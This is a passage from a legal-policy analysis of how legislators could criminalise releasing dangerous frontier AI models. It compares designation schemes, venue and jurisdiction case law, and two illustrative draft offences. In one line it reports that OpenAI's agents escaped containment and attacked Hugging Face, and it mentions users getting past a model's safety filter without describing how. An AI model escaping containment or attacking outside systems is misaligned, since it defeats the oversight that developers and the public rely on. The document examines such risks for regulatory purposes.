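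| Design | What triggers it | Who decides | When a court can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary drug scheduling | Imminent hazard to public safety | Attorney General, through the DEA | At a criminal trial |
| EU designation | High-impact capabilities, or an equivalent impact | European Commission | After the decision |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | After a final order |
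| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | Secretary of Homeland Security | Within 60 days of the order |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent threat of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Before the suspension |

None of the three American proposals was law at the start of December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Trahan released an outline on 19 November,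 but no new text had followed, according to Broadband Breakfast. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, so new versions are likely.

### Notice, and contesting the listing at trial

A drug listing takes effect through the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the law treats publication there as notice to everyone. An order under the FRONTIER Act instead takes effect when officials serve it on the developer. It also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who has actual notice of the order and acts in concert with them.

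This is fairer than expecting every engineer to read the Federal Register. But the bill requires the Secretary to publish only final orders, not the provisional ones that precede them. A cloud company that hosts M might not learn of a provisional order unless someone told it. The court in *Pulungan* objected to similar secrecy in officials' ruling on riflescopes. A regulator should publish every listing on the day it takes effect, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker.

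A defendant may also want to argue that the regulator should never have listed the model. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 20 July, without warning, that forbids M's developer to publish the weights:

| Date | What happens under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| 20 July | The order takes effect |
| 30 July | Last day to apply for a hearing |
| 29 August | Latest date for the Secretary's decision, if the developer applied on the last day |
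| 3 September | The order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |

The Secretary would have to show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but could appoint the hearing officer. No court could review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear constitutional objections to the section or to the Secretary's authority. Only the federal trial court in Washington could hear those objections, in a civil case.

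If a manager uploaded the weights on 1 August anyway, she could face 10 years in prison and might be unable to argue at her trial that the provisional order was unjustified. If the order lapsed in September, she might never be able to argue that anywhere. The bill departs most from *Touby* on this point. Its definition of catastrophic risk is at least as precise as "imminent hazard to the public safety", but the Court also relied on the defendant's right to challenge the order at trial.

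Final orders are less worrying because the developer can sue immediately. The bill bars challenges to a final order's validity in "an action under" its enforcement provisions, but it is unclear whether that includes a criminal prosecution. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), a case about deportation orders, the Supreme Court held that an official order can't conclusively establish an element of a crime if the defendant never had a chance to get judicial review.

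A good compromise would be to have the trial judge decide, before the jury is chosen, whether the regulator had enough evidence to list M. The jury would then decide whether the file was M and whether the manager knew of the listing. She could still go to prison for publishing a model that later turned out to be harmless, but that seems fair if she knowingly ignored a lawful order.

### Speed against accuracy

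According to Epoch AI, a leading model stays at the top for a median of about seven weeks, so a process that takes 6 to 12 months would outlast between three and seven leading models. M could still attack networks after a better model appeared, but a list that contained only M would do little about its successors.

If officials had received M's February results on 1 March and begun work at once, ordinary scheduling would have finished between September and the following March, after the weights were public. The emergency procedure could have finished by 31 March, the day before the partners got access, if officials needed only the minimum notice. At the pace of the two 2011 orders, it would have finished on 13 April or 6 June.

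A fast decision is also more likely to be wrong, and mistakes do more harm when models go out of date so quickly. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders last up to 45 days, nearly the whole seven weeks. The June 2026 export order kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks over a flaw whose seriousness is still disputed. The bill limits the damage by ending final orders after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding to renew them. The Secretary must also answer a request to lift a final order within 14 days of receiving it.

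Judges may be able to act as quickly as officials. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, so Anthropic's design could work in an emergency if Commerce had its evidence ready. The draft tries to help Commerce prepare by requiring outside evaluators who find an imminent threat to tell the department within 72 hours. It is less clear whether a judge with no technical staff could assess a model in an afternoon.

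Another approach is to review every model before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to test a covered model, and sometimes 30 more. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. This protects developers from a slow agency, but a shortage of testers would let dangerous models through. In a criminal law, the deadline would at least let developers and the government know exactly when release becomes legal.

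### Capture and political use

A regulator who can make it a crime to release a particular model has great power over a handful of companies. An official could list one company's model and ignore a rival's that does equally well in the same tests. In drug law, the health department's veto makes this harder. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but may ignore the advice and also chooses who holds that job. If the Secretary has published test methods, a final order must include an assessment that applies them, but a provisional order does not need one.

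The FRONTIER Act makes the emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule. Either rule would discourage improvised orders, though an official could try to get around the FRONTIER Act's by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

Companies may also shape the rules in their own favour. Anthropic's draft would bind Anthropic, but The News International says reporters considered its thresholds high. Laboratories could pay the evaluators who judge them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but evaluators might still want to please a laboratory that could hire them again. In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a company spokesperson described the proposals as "sensible policies". Requiring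 a judge's approval is a safeguard against political misuse, but it also suits a company that lost access to its own models for weeks because of a letter from the Commerce Secretary.

The most likely failure may be that officials designate no models. The same article reports that the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to. If the crime depends entirely on designation, a regulator who doesn't want to act can prevent any prosecution by designating nothing. Drug law lets any interested party petition for a listing. An AI statute could do the same and require a reasoned answer within, say, 30 days. It could also keep a separate offence that needs no designation, such as releasing a model without the required tests.

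The scientific veto is also worth copying. The law could bar the regulator from keeping a model on the list for more than a few weeks unless a technical body had tested it in the same way as comparable models and confirmed that it had the dangerous ability.

### Weights already published

Suppose the regulator lists M on 15 August, two weeks after the developer published the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to comply, but the order would not bind people who had already downloaded M, because they would not be acting in concert with the developer. The Secretary could serve separate orders on any of them who counted as frontier developers, but only if someone could find them. Representative Ted Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act's sponsor, said that his bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models, and called them "a difficult problem" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *‘AI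 Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

Under drug law, which is stricter, anyone who holds a newly listed drug must register or lawfully dispose of it, or risk prosecution. Applying that rule to M would make criminals of thousands of people for keeping a file they had downloaded legally, and it would do little to stop an attacker who had already hidden a copy. The listing could still require hosting sites to remove M and prohibit anyone who knows of the listing from sharing the file. That would make M harder to find, which might keep it from careless users but probably not from determined ones.

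Officials therefore need to decide before the upload. The statute could require developers to give 45 days' notice before publishing a frontier model's weights and to include the test results. M's developer would have had to file by 17 June. If the regulator had not listed M by 1 August, the developer could have published it without breaking the listing rule, though it could still have been guilty of an offence that didn't depend on a list.

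## Where the offence takes place

Releasing M involves people and computers in several states, so a drafter has to decide whose law applies. Federal law covers the whole country, but a state can generally punish only acts that have some link to it. The prosecutor must also bring the case in a proper venue, which is a federal district or, in most state cases, a county.

More than one government may be able to prosecute the same release. The U.S. Code (2010) preserves the power of state courts to try crimes under their own laws. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court let federal prosecutors charge a man with possessing a gun after Alabama had convicted him of possessing the same gun. In *Heath v. Alabama* (1985), the Court let two states prosecute the same murder. If Congress, California and New York all made it a crime to release M, a manager could be tried under all three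 laws.

Suppose M's history involves these places:

| Event | Place |
|---|---|
| The developer trains M | Texas |
| Managers approve the public API | San Francisco |
| An engineer working from home switches it on | Seattle |
| Servers answer customers' requests | Iowa |
| A customer gets past M's filter | Manhattan |
| That customer uses M to attack a hospital's network | Chicago |

### Venue follows the conduct

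Under the Constitution, a federal trial must take place in the state where the defendant committed the crime, before a jury from that state and district. Courts usually locate the crime by its conduct elements, and they ignore its circumstance elements.

In *United States v. Cabrales* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Vickie Cabrales could not be tried in Missouri for laundering money from cocaine sales there, because she had done all the laundering in Florida. She had deposited $40,000 in a Florida bank and then made four withdrawals of $9,500 each. Prosecutors had to prove that she knew the money came from crime, but where that crime happened was irrelevant to venue.

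M's training is like the cocaine sales. The training makes M a frontier model, which is a circumstance of the crime. If the crime is deploying M, training it in Texas doesn't make Texas a proper venue.

Different wording could change that. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Rodriguez-Moreno* (1999), kidnappers took a man from Texas through New Jersey and New York to Maryland, where Rodriguez-Moreno threatened the man with a revolver. Prosecutors charged Rodriguez-Moreno with using a gun "during and in relation to" a violent crime. He argued that only Maryland could try him. The Court refused to look only at the statute's verbs and allowed a trial in New Jersey, because the kidnapping was also part of the conduct. A clause that punished training a model without precautions and then deploying it would likewise have two conduct elements, and prosecutors could choose Texas.

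When a crime spans several districts, the U.S. Code's *Offenses begun in one district and completed in another* lets prosecutors choose any district where it "was begun, continued, or completed". They need to prove venue only by a preponderance of the evidence, but must do so separately for each count. If opening M's API and publishing its weights are separate counts, a venue that is proper for one may be improper for the other.

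### Hackers, servers and victims

Venue is difficult to determine for computer crimes because an attacker can reach victims in many districts without leaving home. In the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (2014), Auernheimer was in Arkansas and his partner was in San Francisco. They used a program to collect 114,000 iPad customers' email addresses from AT&T servers in Texas and Georgia, and Auernheimer gave the list to a journalist. Prosecutors tried him in New Jersey, where about 4,500 of the customers lived. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

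The Third Circuit threw out the conviction. The main charge concerned accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information, and neither had happened in New Jersey. Prosecutors also argued that Auernheimer had failed to get permission from customers in the state. The court answered that a failure to act can determine venue only if the law already required the act.

The location of the offence matters when the crime is failing to withdraw a dangerous model or failing to report a test result. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that prosecutors could bring certain cases about official filings only in Washington, D.C., where the filings were due, although the defendants lived in Colorado and Washington State. A drafter who creates a duty to report should therefore specify where a failure to report takes place.

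A defendant who successfully challenges the venue may still be tried again. In *Smith v. United States* (2023), a man in Mobile, Alabama, took the coordinates of artificial fishing reefs from a company's website. The servers were in Orlando, but prosecutors tried him in northern Florida, where the company had its headquarters. An appeals court held that this was the wrong venue for the charge of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Supreme Court did not review that ruling, but it held unanimously that the Constitution allowed a new trial. A mistake about venue would therefore probably not protect M's developer permanently, but it would give the defence a preview of the prosecution's evidence and could waste years.

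### Intentions and effects

The newest ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), makes the wording of the clause even more important. FBI agents from San Francisco interviewed Ahmad Abouammo at his home in Seattle. While they waited, he went upstairs, made a fake invoice and emailed it to one of them. Prosecutors tried him in San Francisco for falsifying a document with intent to obstruct an investigation.

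The Court unanimously held that only the Seattle district could try him on that charge. The statute prohibited falsifying the document, and he had finished doing that before he sent it. His intention to affect an investigation in California didn't matter, because a mental state doesn't change where an act took place. By the same reasoning, managers' knowledge in San Francisco that M is unsafe would not make San Francisco a proper venue, but their order to release M might, because giving an order is an act.

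The Court relied partly on *United States v. Johnson* (1944), about a law against using the mail to send dentures made by a non-dentist into another state. The crime was complete once the sender posted the dentures in Illinois, so prosecutors could not try him in Delaware, where they arrived. Congress responded with a broader rule, now in the U.S. Code, that lets prosecutors try an offence involving the mail or interstate transportation in any district from, through or into which the mail or goods move. Prosecutors would probably argue that sending M's answers or weights over the internet is interstate transportation. The argument would be stronger if the statute expressly covered transmission.

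The location of a crime's effects can also determine venue if the statute makes those effects part of the crime. The Third Circuit gave the example of a federal offence of breaking into a computer and recklessly causing damage, which prosecutors could charge where the damage occurred. If the deployment crime has no result element, the attack in Chicago would not allow a trial there.

### What each verb selects

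The next table applies likely wordings to the public API that opened on 1 May. "Arguable" means that either side could win.

| Conduct in the clause | San Francisco: approval | Seattle: switching on | Iowa: servers | Manhattan: customer | Chicago: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve deployment | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Deploy | Arguable | Yes | Probably | Arguable | No |
| Make available to another person | Arguable | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
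| Place on the market | Arguable | No | Probably | No | No |
| Deploy and thereby damage a computer | Arguable | Yes | Probably | Arguable | Yes |

"Deploy" describes what the developer does. "Make available to another person" mentions a recipient, so prosecutors have a better argument for the customer's district. But the developer could compare itself to the man who posted the dentures, and argue that it had made M available as soon as anyone could sign up. "Supply to a person" would answer this argument, because nothing is supplied until somebody receives access.

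"Place on the market" means the first supply, which happened on 1 April. If the first partner was in Denver, prosecutors could probably choose Colorado. The Seattle engineer's work in May and the Manhattan customer's subscription came too late to matter. San Francisco remains a possible venue only if managers there also approved the partners' access, and Iowa only if the servers there also answered the partners' requests.

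Internal use involves no customer, so if the crime is using M, it probably takes place where the developer's staff use M and where the servers run. If 12 of the 200 engineers who started using M in March work from home in New York, the developer is using M in New York, even though it has no office there. If the crime is instead failing to contain M, prosecutors could probably choose the district where somebody else's computer is, because M's access to that computer is part of the crime.

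Publication clearly starts where someone uploads the file. If the Seattle engineer sends M's weights to a download site with servers in Virginia, Seattle and Virginia are both plausible venues. People may download the file in all 94 federal districts, but under a clause that says only "publish", the crime may be complete before anyone does.

Prosecutors could sometimes avoid these limits by charging a conspiracy. They can bring that charge wherever any conspirator took a step to carry out the agreement. If M's managers agreed to release a model they knew was unsafe, the engineer's work in Seattle could allow a trial there, provided she was part of the agreement.

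### How far a state can reach

New York's amended RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, adds that large developers must file a disclosure statement even if they develop, deploy or operate these models only "in part" in New York. A drafter might want to copy this wording.

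The words "in part" would be very broad in a criminal statute. If one engineer writes test software for a model, M, in Brooklyn, that may count as developing M "in part" in New York. Where M is "operating" is less clear. Suppose a customer in Manhattan asks M to repair a program. The computation takes place on a server in Iowa, but M may change files on a computer in Manhattan. A criminal statute should specify whether M operates at the server, at the customer's computer or at both.

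The classic case on crimes committed from outside a state is *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911). Michigan charged Daily, a Chicago businessman, with fraud for selling used machinery to a state prison as new. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state can punish acts outside its borders "intended to produce and producing detrimental effects" inside them.

This rule fits a hacker who uses M to attack a hospital in Buffalo, but it fits the developer less well, because a reckless manager doesn't intend an attack and a crime that is complete on release doesn't require one. New York would do better to rely on the developer's deliberate supply of M to customers in the state. The *Model Penal Code* supports this approach, since it allows a state to punish conduct outside its borders if the statute expressly covers it, the conduct has a reasonable relation to a legitimate interest of the state, and the defendant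 knows or should know that the conduct is likely to affect that interest.

New York might still struggle to bring a manager to trial. States must surrender fugitives to one another, but someone who was not in New York at the time of the crime is not a fugitive from that state. California's governor could extradite her to New York but might not have to.

The Constitution's commerce clause also limits state laws that burden interstate trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions. Most of the pigs were raised in other states, so the ban affected farms outside California. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls business in other states.

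A New York ban on supplying unsafe models to New Yorkers resembles the pork law because it treats local and outside companies alike and applies to what they sell in the state, even if they have to change M everywhere to comply. A ban on serving M to customers in Ohio would be much harder to defend, because the Court treated laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state as a different matter. *Ross* also doesn't protect a law that discriminates against companies from other states. The justices disagreed about when courts should weigh a law's burdens against its benefits.

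A state crime also risks federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that an executive order tells agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order alone can't repeal a New York criminal law, but Congress could override that law.

### Developers and customers abroad

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Under *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a court first looks for a clear sign that the statute applies abroad. If there is none, the court identifies the statute's "focus", meaning what it mainly regulates or protects, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

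A U.S. law may not apply even when some of the conduct or its effects occur in the United States. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), investors alleged a fraud that partly took place in Florida, but they had bought their shares in Australia. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the securities law focused on purchases and sales in the United States, so the deception in Florida was not enough. In *Abitron Austria v. Hetronic International* (2023), an American maker of remote controls for cranes sued foreign companies that used its trademarks, mostly in Europe. The Court held that the relevant trademark provisions covered only use of the marks in American commerce, so they did not reach use abroad even if it confused customers in the United States.

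Suppose a French company runs a model as dangerous as M on servers in Ireland and sells access in Chicago. If the statute uses only the word "deploy", the company could argue that it deployed the model in Europe and that only the effects occurred in Chicago. Conversely, if M's developer served only German customers from Iowa, it could cite *Morrison* to argue that the law was about supplying Americans. The statute should expressly cover supply from abroad to people in the United States and supply from the United States to anyone.

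Even a clearly worded law might not lead to a trial. Extradition treaties usually require the act to be a crime in both countries, and France, for example, may have no comparable offence. Prosecutors might then have to wait for an executive to travel to the United States. If she had committed the crime entirely abroad, the U.S. Code would allow a trial in the district where she was arrested or first brought.

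Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based, so it covers M's developer. The Act also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if people use the systems' output in the Union.

The rule about output is too broad for a prison offence. An accountant in Ohio could use an app built on M to write a report, and a colleague could forward it to Berlin without telling her. A recital limits the rule to output "intended to be used in the Union", and a criminal statute should put that limit in the offence itself.

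### Blocking users by location

A developer can try to stay outside a state's law by refusing to serve people there. It can check the rough location of a customer's internet address, their billing address and their phone number's country code. Checking these is much easier than checking nationality, which Anthropic could not do reliably when the June 2026 export order required it. But a customer can use a virtual private network, which makes a request appear to come from somewhere else.

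If 3,000 New Yorkers try to use M and the developer blocks 99 percent of them, 30 still get through. Those 30 should not make the developer guilty if it used the checks that the statute requires and closed accounts once it learned that their owners were in New York. The developer should be guilty if it blocked New York internet addresses but kept sending invoices to New York offices. Terms of service that forbid use in New York should not be enough to avoid guilt.

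Blocking downloads from a particular state is almost useless for published weights. M's developer could refuse downloads from New York on 1 August, but someone in New Jersey could repost the file within minutes. If each state treated a file as supplied there whenever its residents could download it, any one state could in effect set the rule for the whole country. This is one of the strongest reasons to make publication a federal offence.

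### Writing the place into the statute

Congress sometimes specifies where a crime takes place. Under the U.S. Code, a killer commits murder where he inflicts the injury, even if the victim dies elsewhere. The mail fraud statute instead builds the location into the offence. According to the Justice Department's *Venue in Mail Fraud*, the statute penalises placing mail, taking it and causing its delivery at a particular place.

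The mail fraud approach is safer because the U.S. Supreme Court left open in *Abouammo* how far a special venue clause can reach beyond the places where the conduct happened. In *Federal criminal venue after Abouammo*, Coleman (2026) expects litigation about this and suggests that such a clause needs at least a rational connection to the crime. For example, Congress could not sensibly require every bank fraud trial to take place in Arkansas. A clause that lets prosecutors try M's developer wherever M later causes harm has a stronger connection to the crime than that, but the crime may have been complete months before the harm.

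A drafter could therefore define the conduct as approving access to an unsafe frontier model, opening that access, operating the model for others or supplying it to a person. A venue clause could confirm that the offence takes place wherever the defendant does any of these things and, for supply, also where the recipient is. Prosecutors could then bring the case in San Francisco, Seattle, Iowa or Manhattan without relying on the attack in Chicago.

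If a trial can be held in any customer's district, prosecutors could choose the one with the most sympathetic jurors, because M may have customers in every district. A judge can move a trial for the convenience of the parties and witnesses, but only if the defendant asks. It would be fairer to allow a trial in a customer's district only if the defendant acted from abroad or concealed where it acted. M's developer would then face trial in San Francisco, Seattle or Iowa, where most of the witnesses and records are likely to be.

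A state statute should require a link between the offence and the state. New York could limit its offence to people who approve, open or operate access to a model from inside the state, or who knowingly supply one to someone there. A website that New Yorkers can see should not be enough, nor should one remote employee there who worked on an unrelated part of M. The link should be an element of the crime, so that a jury has to find it beyond a reasonable doubt. The state could also bar a second prosecution after another jurisdiction has convicted or acquitted the same person for the same release, since the Constitution would not prevent one.

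## A draft clause and how it handles hard cases

A legislature could make the crime depend on what a model can do, or on whether somebody defied a regulator's order about it. The two drafts here illustrate those approaches, and neither comes from a real bill. They leave out the penalty because it doesn't affect who is guilty.

### Draft A: a stated capability (illustration)

> 1. A person commits an offence by supplying a covered model, keeping it available to others, or using it outside contained testing, while it has the stated capability.
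> 2. The person must know that the facts in clause 1 are true, or consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk that they are. This requirement does not apply to the number of operations in clause 3.
> 3. A covered model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any copy or modified version of one.
> 4. A model has the stated capability if, in the form in which the person supplies or uses it, it takes over the published test network in at least five of ten runs. A run counts if the same method could work against a real network.
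> 5. Contained testing is evaluation on computers with no direct or indirect connection to any computer outside the test environment.
> 6. The offence continues while the model stays available or in use. A person who learns of the capability only after supplying the model or starting to use it has 72 hours to stop.
> 7. The offence covers supply or use from inside the United States, and supply to a person there. A person commits one offence per model, but publishing its weights is a separate offence.

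| Phrase | Choice it reflects |
|---|---|
| "A person" | Anyone can be guilty, including a thief or a cloud company |
| "keeping it available" | Failing to withdraw a model counts |
| "using it" | Internal deployment counts |
| "outside contained testing" | Only sealed tests are exempt |
| "consciously disregard" | Recklessness is enough |
| "does not apply to the number of operations" | Strict liability for compute, but not for danger |
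| "more than 10^26 operations" | The usual American threshold, with no error margin |
| "any copy or modified version" | A derivative model inherits the original's compute |
| "in the form in which the person supplies or uses it" | An API's filter counts, but published weights have no filter |
| "at least five of ten runs" | A fixed score, not an estimated success rate |
| "72 hours" | A short period for withdrawal |
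| "supply to a person there" | Foreign suppliers are covered |

### Draft B: a designated model (illustration)

> 1. A person commits an offence by knowingly supplying a designated model, keeping it available to others or using it, after notice of the designation.
> 2. A designated model is one that the regulator has named in a published order still in force, or any copy or modified version of that model.
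> 3. The regulator may name a model only after finding an imminent risk that it will cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
> 4. A person has notice once the regulator serves the order on them or they know of it.
> 5. Before the jury is chosen, the defendant may ask the judge to decide whether the regulator had enough evidence for its finding.
> 6. The offence continues while the model stays available or in use. Clause 7 of Draft A also applies.

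The annotations compare the draft clause with the emergency power in the U.S. House of Representatives version of the FRONTIER Act, because that is the closest real text.

| Phrase | Choice it reflects |
|---|---|
| "A person" | Wider than the FRONTIER Act, which binds the developer's group and people acting in concert with it |
| "knowingly" | Knowledge of the facts is enough, while the FRONTIER Act requires a willful violation |
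| "using it" | No exception for testing |
| "any copy or modified version" | Descent from the named model is enough, even if the new version is harmless |
| "imminent risk" | The regulator judges the danger, and the jury never does |
| "once the person knows of it" | Publishing the order is not notice to everyone |
| "ask the judge to decide" | A defendant can contest the designation at trial |

### Eight cases

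Suppose the developer's engineers and its 40 partners use M without its filter, while API customers use it with the filter on. The managers have read the February results, in which two of M's six successes relied on an exposed password. The regulator serves and publishes an order naming M on 20 July, except in the last row, where it does so on 6 August. Each row covers only the act described.

| Case | Draft A: who and when | Hardest to prove | Draft B: who and when | Hardest to prove |
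|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, 1 March: internal use | Developer and the managers who approved it, from 1 March | Capability, because of the password runs | Nobody until 20 July, then the developer and managers who let the use continue | Which managers let it continue |
| M, 1 April: 40 partners | Developer and managers, from 1 April; any partner that knew the results | Capability | Nobody until 20 July, then the developer and any partner with notice | Each partner's notice |
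| M, 1 May: public API | Probably nobody, since M failed all ten runs with its filter on | Capability through the filter | Nobody until 20 July, then the developer, even with the filter on | That the API still ran M, if the developer claims to have replaced it |
| M, 1 August: published weights | Developer and managers, on 1 August | Capability, though experts can repeat the test | Developer and managers with notice, on 1 August | Each manager's notice |
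| Rival model estimated at 0.97 × 10^26 operations | Nobody, if the estimate is right | Compute | Nobody, unless the regulator names that model | That an order covers it |
| Thief posts M's weights on 25 July | The thief, on 25 July | That the thief knew of the danger or ignored it | The thief, only if he had notice | Notice |
| Student releases a fine-tuned copy of M in September | The student, on release, if the copy still passes the test | Her state of mind | The student, on release, if she knew of the order | That she knew her copy came from M |
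| Researchers find a way past the API's filter on 30 July, after 90 days of service | Developer and managers who know, from 2 August | When each manager found out | Developer and managers with notice, from 6 August | Which managers kept the API running |

Under Draft A, giving M to 40 known partners in the spring is a crime, but opening it to the public a month later probably isn't, because only the public version has the filter. This result is odd but defensible if the filter works. In the last row, it doesn't. M had the capability through the API all along, but nobody knew, so the developer is guilty only if it leaves the API open after the 72 hours.

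Under Draft B, the developer commits no crime during the 141 days between 1 March and 20 July. After that, the developer is much easier to convict than under Draft A.

The rival model is the closest case to the compute threshold. It would cross the threshold if its true total were only about 3 percent above the estimate, but prosecutors would have to prove that beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Repairing Draft A

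**A user who read the test results.** A bookkeeper downloads M in August, reads the developer's report on the February tests, and uses M to sort invoices. She is guilty under the clause because she is using a covered model outside contained testing and knows what it can do. A colleague who uses M without reading the report is probably innocent. Limiting "using it" to the developer and to anyone who lets the model act on a computer without approving each step would fix this. It would also leave out some dangerous users, such as a person who approves every step of an attack, but prosecutors could still charge that person with hacking.

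**A careful test with one outside connection.** Suppose M's safety team tests the model on isolated computers that can fetch software from a single approved server, which is connected to the internet. Nothing goes wrong, but the test isn't contained and the team knows about the connection. Under the U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act, this would probably count as "red-teaming", which has to take place in a "controlled environment", but the bill doesn't define that phrase. A more precise fix would allow connections that a named officer has approved and logged in advance.

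This drawback is serious, because OpenAI's agents got out through a similar route before they attacked Hugging Face. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wants to add such language to the bill because of that incident. Whoever writes it will have to decide whether a model with an approved connection still counts as contained.

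**An equally dangerous model below the threshold.** If the rival model also succeeds in six of ten runs, its developer can still publish the weights without committing the offence, because the model is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 7 × 10^25 operations would bring the model under the clause, but more developers would then have to test their models before release, including many whose models turn out to be harmless.

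Draft A doesn't cover a model whose only dangerous ability is helping someone make a nerve agent, because that danger isn't on its list. The legislature could add a chemical weapons test to clause 4, but publishing the test might help an attacker. If the legislature also enacted Draft B, the regulator could name such a model without a published test.

### Repairing Draft B

**A harmless modified version.** A firm that knows about the order commits a crime by supplying a translation tool made from M, even if the tool can no longer attack networks. Adding "that still has the ability described in the order" to the end of clause 2 would fix this, but prosecutors would then have to test each modified version and defend the score at trial.

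**A hospital that needs time to switch.** A hospital runs its appointment system on M's API. The order arrives at nine in the morning, and the developer keeps the API open until evening so that the hospital can move to another model. Under Draft B, the developer has committed the offence. The AI Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and it suggests moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act requires every order to include a timeline for compliance. Draft B could likewise say "after the deadline in the order". But the order is public, so anyone who wanted to misuse M would know how long they had left.

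**A release before the regulator acts.** Draft B's largest gap is those 141 days. The FRONTIER Act would narrow a gap like this by requiring licensed evaluators to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. But only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire such evaluators, and M's developer may be much smaller.

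A broader fix would require every developer of a covered model to send its test results to the regulator 30 days before giving outsiders access. For M, the deadline would be 2 March, and the regulator could have named M before the partners received it. Outside access to harmless models would also be delayed by a month, and M's internal use in March would remain lawful unless the regulator acted at once.

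**A supplier that never heard of the order.** A cloud company that hosts its own copy of M can lawfully keep doing so if nobody has served the order on it and its managers don't know about it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that receives an order must notify the technology's operators and users as far as practicable. Draft B could impose the same duty and treat anyone who receives the message as having notice of the order. But thousands of people, some of them criminals, would then learn that M is unusually dangerous and that they may have little time left to copy it.

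### If a state enacted Draft A

A federal law could displace a state version. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes this as matching preemption to the functions the Act covers. Draft A is a ban on supply and use, so it probably falls outside all three areas. But the U.S. House of Representatives text would also let states keep criminal laws on the use of AI "provided that no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" concerning training, evaluation or release. M's developer would argue that Congress meant to protect it from this kind of law.

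That argument may soon weaken. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representative Trahan's November outline would leave more protective state laws in place, though she had not released the full text by 29 November. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would override certain state laws, including some in California.

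### Questions to ask about a bill

- On what date would the developer of a recent model first have committed the offence? If two careful readers give different dates, the conduct element is too vague.
- Does the bill cover work inside the company? A rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues.
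- Is the threshold written correctly? The July text of the FRONTIER Act prints it as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. A court would almost certainly correct the mistake, but a criminal statute should not depend on that.
- Who can change the definition of a covered model? Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new one, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, Biometric Update reports.
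- Which companies and people can be guilty? The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as one that controls or is controlled "through an intermediary", so a subsidiary that the developer owns directly might not count.
- What must the defendant have known: the facts, the danger or the law?
- Do testers assess the model with its safeguards, and how hard may they try to defeat them?
- Could a safety researcher commit the offence by doing her job?
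- What must a developer do when it discovers a danger after release, and how long does it have?
- Who decides that a model is dangerous, and can a defendant contest the decision? Anthropic's draft would leave it to a federal judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called that draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.
- Will the evidence still exist at trial? The AI Kill Switch Act would make a company that receives an order preserve the model's weights and its operating data.
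- How many offences is one release, and where can prosecutors bring the case?
- Which harmless act would the bill punish, and which dangerous one would it miss? A sponsor who can't name one of each probably hasn't tested the wording.
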